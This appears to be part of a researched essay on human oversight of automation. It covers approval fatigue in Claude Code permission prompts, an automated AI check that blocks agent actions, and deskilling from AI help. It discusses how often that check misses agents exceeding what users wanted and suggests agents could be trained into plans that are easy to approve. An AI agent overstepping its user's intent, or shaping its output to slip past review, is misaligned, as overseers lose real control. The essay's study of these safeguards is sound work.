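Many of the medication warnings that doctors dismiss deserve to be dismissed. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, judged 53% of the dismissals they examined to be appropriate. The share varied by type of alert, from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for advice on patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that told doctors to dismiss fewer alerts would waste a lot of their time on allergy warnings. It would do better to find out which alerts doctors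 wrongly ignore, and remove some of the others.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. But the researchers found no effect of workload, and clinicians did not gradually tire of a newly introduced reminder. The problem therefore seems to have been uninformative reminders more than heavy workloads.

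### Taking back control of a car

A driver who supervises an automated car has almost nothing to do until something goes wrong, and then has to act quickly. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, and their times were longer and varied more if they had been reading a newspaper. Drivers respond faster in emergencies, but they may not drive well immediately after taking the wheel. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

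At 45 miles per hour, a car travels 66 feet every second. A designer who plans for the average driver will leave many others too little time to react, so slow reaction times matter more than average ones.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

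The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes when the car approached the site at 45 miles per hour.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg. It tracked her from then on but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
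| About 1 second | The operator, who had been looking down towards her mobile phone, looked back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left |
| Impact | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Mackworth's participants missed signals while trying to watch, whereas the operator was looking at her phone. But the investigators called such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and said that Uber had not adequately recognised or controlled the risk.

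Uber's design also left the operator as almost the only protection. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it required harder braking than the system allowed. The system did not brake hard to reduce the impact either, but relied on the operator to act. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Volvo later ran 20 simulations, and the car avoided the crash in 17, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

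The investigators also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* reports. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available while its own software was driving. That protects pedestrians even when the operator looks away, which more training could not guarantee.

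The crash shows that a company can put a person in the loop while removing the equipment that would have compensated for that person's most predictable mistake, although a single case can't establish how often operators lose attention.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

People who answer dozens of permission requests in a row from a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can develop approval fatigue, meaning they keep clicking "approve" but stop reading closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of this so far.

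Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in an environment prepared for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. An automated check, in which a separate AI model decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 89% of the same commands.

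Anthropic's totals show how the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers were less likely to stop the commands that the check missed (about 5%) than those it caught (about 15%).

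Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers with long sessions may also have differed from the rest. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved so many dangerous commands, because about five in six approved one even near the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered.

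The code wasn't the testers' own. A developer whose work is at risk might read more carefully, or might know immediately that a particular folder must not be deleted. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions because it sells models for long, unattended tasks. Finally, a comparison based only on dangerous commands favours a strict check, because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

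An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives figures on that last point. On 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the check, so these figures may not describe the current version.

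Records of ordinary use show that people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. The 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 98% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. The rejected plans are more informative because they show that the same kind of user does read plans and object to them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user cares about, while a command may be a line of code that looks much like the previous thirty. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

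Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Manual approval also did worse in the experiment. However, users chose their own settings, another AI model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not represent the rest.

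### Fewer decisions, chosen by what is at stake

Agent developers increasingly want their agents to ask people less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. The calculation used earlier for insurance claims supports this. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and catches 60% of mistakes. A 90-second check then costs $1.50.

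| Action | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that the user can easily restore | 2% | $10 | $0.12 |
| Permanently delete customer records | 0.1% | $50,000 | $30 |

The edit is 20 times as likely to be wrong, but checking it isn't worth the money, because the user can undo it. The case for skipping such checks is even stronger than the calculation suggests, since each unnecessary request may lower the 60% for the requests that matter. Similarly, Claude Code's automated mode lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, because developers can review and reverse those edits later, but it checks most commands that could affect anything outside the project.

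The best evidence for sorting by seriousness comes from drug alerts. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One divided its alerts into three levels of severity and interrupted doctors only for the upper two, while the other showed every alert the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. They accepted 100% and 34% of the most severe alerts, but the first hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100% is not evidence that doctors paid attention. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

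Grouping approvals into larger decisions is less well supported. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then show the user all the changes together, so that the user can more easily judge how they fit. This could work well for reversible edits, but a large batch can be too long to read, as many code reviewers already complain, and reviewing it afterward is too late to stop an irreversible action. Approving a plan in advance can also miss actions, because the agent may later do something the plan didn't mention. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers nevertheless treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Approving plans and batches can therefore replace many small approvals, but a user still needs to approve each irreversible step before the agent takes it.

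### Breaks and planted mistakes

Good evidence supports taking breaks during continuous watching. In a 1958 experiment that *The vigilance decrement* describes, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Such short pauses take up about a tenth of the working day. But if reviewers alternated half an hour of checking with half an hour of rest, the insurer with 50 hours of daily work would need 13 reviewers instead of seven. Giving reviewers other useful work between sessions avoids some of this lost time. However, even a well-rested reviewer may miss mistakes because they are rare.

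People's tendency to miss rare errors is harder to overcome. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier experiments. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. Adding a five-second delay to an "approve" button is therefore unlikely to help much.

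Adding more targets helps people find the real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in only one of every ten displays. They added 50 extra displays, either all or half of which contained a T, and told the students the right answer after each extra display. The students found more of the real targets, whether the extra displays came in a block or were spread through the session. A later experiment suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

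Planted targets mostly helped students find similar targets. When students had to look for both a T and an O, finding planted Ts did little to help them notice an O. A reviewer who practises on planted cases of one kind of mistake may therefore remain poor at noticing others.

Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies improved detection in earlier work by Wolfe's group. That remedy, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

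Planted cases are more clearly useful for measuring reviewers. Airport software in many countries adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of real bags, and tells screeners when they have spotted a fake. In the United States, screeners who fall below a monthly standard must retrain. Evans and colleagues showed that hospitals could do something similar, since none of their radiologists reported recognising a planted scan. But each radiologist saw only about eight, which is too few to judge an individual. Even with 20 planted mistakes, a reviewer who normally catches 70% could easily catch from 10 to 18. An organisation would need many more planted cases to discipline anyone fairly.

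Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss test cases get a break, a change of task or more training. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may respond by improving their measured results instead of their reviewing. A reviewer could, for example, leave each request open for a minute without reading it.

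### Who checks the automated check

The permission-prompt study suggests that automated first checks are the strongest remedy, and the breast-screening trial in which software sorted the scans supports this. But an automated check also needs oversight, and its mistakes are rarer and harder to notice than those of the agent it supervises. The National Academies chapter describes the same problem in older control systems. Operators no longer have to watch for ordinary signals when instruments detect them, but the vigilance problem returns when the instruments malfunction or something unusual happens.

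Claude Code has a similar problem. If the check blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the software goes back to asking the user, who may have been away for hours and now has to make sense of an unusually troublesome session. Unlike a driver, the user can take as long as necessary because the agent waits.

Reviewing a random sample of the actions the check allows would reveal little. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the check stops 89 of the dangerous actions. A person who reviewed 1,000 of the allowed actions at 90 seconds each would spend 25 hours and have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 11 dangerous ones. The insurer's random audit worked because forgeries were much more common, at one claim in a hundred.

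Testing the check with known dangerous commands is much more efficient. If engineers give it 200, it should miss about 22, and they would notice if an update raised that to 50. The tests don't require anyone to stay alert, and fixing a fault improves later decisions. Overseeing one check this way is more manageable than having thousands of users read every command, so the objection isn't a reason to reject the remedy.

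However, testing with known commands can only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. The 52 real cases in Anthropic's earlier test came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Only the user could say whether they had agreed. If people stop looking at what their agents do, companies will have fewer real cases to test with. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

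## What happens to people's skills

To review a high-stakes change properly, a person needs to understand the work almost well enough to do it. Most people gain that understanding through practice, and machines now do much of the work they would have practised on. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has four steps:

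1. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. They leave the operator with the rest, which is mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. The operator stops practising the routine work. Physical skills fade without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need.
3. The machine usually needs help when something has gone wrong, so taking over requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day.
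4. The operator therefore faces the hardest cases with the least preparation.

Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the process settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process swing back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may do the same, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

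The paper covers three problems that are easy to confuse:

| Problem | Example at an insurer or software company |
|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A veteran claims handler can no longer estimate a repair cost without the model's figure |
| Never acquiring it | A new handler has only ever seen claims with a recommendation attached |
| Losing track of the situation | An expert programmer has to fix code that an agent wrote overnight |

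The first two are forms of deskilling. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The third can happen to a fully skilled person within hours. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine doesn't have time to do this, and more training would not give them that time.

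### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 they began using software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The software was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unaided examinations in roughly the three months before and after it arrived:

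| | Before AI | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared among most of the doctors and pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

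The patients in the later group were also slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that busier or more tired doctors may have found fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months.

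The last column of the table gives some support to these doubts. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. If the software helps, a loss of unaided skill would not explain the drop, but a change in workload or patients might. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with unaided doctors whose performance had already declined.

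Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did only 18% fewer unaided examinations than before. A change in attention seems more plausible. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the software to mark something may search less carefully when it is off.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens after the software is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

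| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may be temporary. A temporary effect would fit a change in attention. But it would only slightly reassure hospitals, because those that adopt the software will probably keep it. Their doctors would then work unaided mainly during a breakdown, when they are still used to relying on it.

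The evidence for the less experienced doctors is weaker. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group reached that phase an average of about two years after starting the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues see the same weakness in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline.

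### Airline pilots flying by hand

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

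In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann did find a difference in manual skill when 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since the researchers did not assign pilots to routes at random. Still, the result matches the prediction in Bainbridge's second step and suggests that a long career does not make up for a lack of recent practice.

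### Students with a chatbot

Experiments on learning can assign people at random, so they give clearer evidence about skills that people never acquire. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots based on GPT-4 in high-school mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish school took part over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

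In each session, students first practised on problems with their notes and textbook. Some also had an ordinary chatbot, and others had a tutor version that gave hints without giving away the answer. Everyone then took an exam without any help. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, and KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* give these results:

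| Compared with students who had no chatbot | Practice problems | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor version | 127% better | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues say students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor version avoided most of the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those with only books, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. A teacher or manager who looked only at the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were very successful.

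A longer study tested whether learners can limit their own use of help. In an experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, more than 200 members of chess clubs trained with an AI tutor for three months. All got tips at moments the software chose. Half could also ask for help whenever they liked, including the best move. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, those with help on demand improved by 30% and the others by 64%, and the gap was still there weeks later.

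The players with help on demand used it sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves, although some told interviewers they knew it would hurt their play. Strong players overused it too, and motivated ones did only somewhat better. The experiment shows that the design of the help matters, but it doesn't show whether either group learned more than it would have without AI, because everyone had AI tips.

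### Programmers who don't know their own code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning at work by giving 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. All of them then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 65%, a difference of roughly 4 points.

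The programmers with AI were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

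Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
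| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven programmers who asked only about concepts scored as well as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so the higher scorers may have been more curious or more able. They also took the quiz right after the tasks, and those who scored lower might catch up if they kept using the library.

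An agent that edits the code itself leaves the user with even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent and half with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they then did much worse on questions about their own page, such as which functions it contained or what a piece of its code was for. They did not do much worse on questions about what would happen if the code changed.

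This is closer to losing track of the situation than to losing a skill, since the two groups had similar knowledge of web programming beforehand. In both groups, students who knew more understood their pages better, so programming knowledge was still useful to people who had an agent. When the students then had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent, those who had used it did not do much better, although they started from more complete pages. Students who copied and pasted the instructions as a prompt, or accepted edits automatically, tended to understand their pages less well. Many users recognised that they understood less, but Balepur and colleagues report that users still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

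### What people report, and what a brain recording can show

The evidence on critical thinking at work is mostly self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. Many also said their effort had moved from finding information to checking it.

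The survey can't show that anyone's ability declined. Someone may sensibly think less about a task the AI does well, just as people don't check a calculator's addition. People are also poor judges of their own effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI help raised programmers' measured workload while they tried to understand code, even though the work felt easier.

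Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools (*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, 2025). Activity in different parts of the brain was least coordinated in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, most of that group could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written.

This doesn't prove lasting harm, though many news reports treated it as proof. A person who does less of the writing should show less of the brain activity that goes with writing, and a recording made at the time can't show what that person could do a month later. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and the unaided writers used it. The former ChatGPT users' brain activity was less coordinated than that of practised unaided writers, but there were only nine former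 users, and the writers they were compared with had already written three essays unaided. In a 2026 comment, Milos Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the analysis of the recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. The difficulty with quoting is easier to interpret, and it is consistent with the poor recall that Balepur and colleagues found among users of coding agents.

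### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents do less of the underlying work, so their skill and judgment decline and they approve more without real scrutiny. They add that if developers then treat those approvals as a sign of success, training will favour agents whose plans are easy to skim and approve, which weakens scrutiny further.

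The evidence for the links varies a good deal:

| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People understand less of the work when a machine does it | Shown in short experiments with programmers |
| Learners who hand over the work acquire less skill | Shown in randomised experiments with students and programmers |
| Experts lose skill through long use | Mixed: a fall in Poland, no change in Norway |
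| Overseers with less skill miss more of the machine's errors | Indirect: less experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often |
| Poor approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | Inferred, and described by Mitchell and colleagues as a potential loop |

The first two links also don't fully support the slogan. These experiments show that people learn little when they hand over the work, but not that checking it carefully does harm. The few programmers who questioned the AI about its code did well on the quiz. The danger is probably greatest for people who are overseers in name but have stopped reading the AI's output. The programming experiments lasted an hour or two, so they can't show what a year of supervising agents does to someone's skills.

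To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how well people will adapt. The chess players are a better reason for doubt, because they had three months to adapt and used the help more and more.

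### Skills that people can afford to lose

Nobody needs to keep every skill. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz, partly because remembering the exact form of a command matters less when an AI can supply it. They tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the ideas behind the library, because people need those skills to supervise a machine.

Whether a loss of skill matters depends on how often people have to work without the machine. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before a clinic adopts AI, 32% with it, and only 22% without it once they depend on it. If the software works in a share u of examinations, the average percentage is 32u + 22(1 − u), which is above 28 only when u is more than 0.6. A clinic whose software works 99% of the time would therefore find adenomas in more patients than before, despite the loss of skill. The calculation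 is less reassuring for pilots, who rarely have to take over, because one failure can kill everyone on board.

People can also learn from machine output. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants, in which people given hints written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17% in mathematics, compared with about 2% for people given no help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it, but they compared only six doctors and did not assign them to the two groups at random.

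Engineers quoted in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) say that AI makes it much easier to pick up new tools and languages. They could be right even if they would fail a quiz like Shen and Tamkin's, because a person can become productive with a tool without understanding it well enough to notice when the AI misuses it.

### Practising without the machine

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, and she recommended simulators where that was impractical. A crude simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending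 on training, because their operators get the least practice. Employers who bought the system to save on labour may find that hard to accept.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people regularly work without AI and move between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The pilot studies support regular practice. However, the Polish doctors were already alternating between days with and without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI was the cause, alternating was not enough to prevent the decline. A clinic could track each doctor's results on unaided days and offer coaching if they drop, but it would need many examinations per doctor to tell a real decline from bad luck.

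For learners, there is better evidence for attempting the task first. This keeps the effort that the ordinary chatbot removed, and in laboratory experiments it made people less likely to accept wrong advice. The chess study suggests that the software should require the attempt, because learners who can skip the effort usually will. Hamsa Bastani proposes making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session, though the chess experiment did not test either limit. A delay may achieve little if students simply wait, so it might be better to require an attempt before showing the hint.

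An insurer could combine the two remedies by hiding the model's recommendation on one claim in ten until the handler has entered a decision. The handler would still see the recommendation before the decision became final, so the insurer would lose some time but keep the model's help. New handlers could start with the recommendation hidden on every claim, then on fewer claims as they improved. Because the log would record the handler's answer separately from the model's, the insurer could check whether a handler's unaided judgment was declining and work out whose answer to trust when the two disagree.
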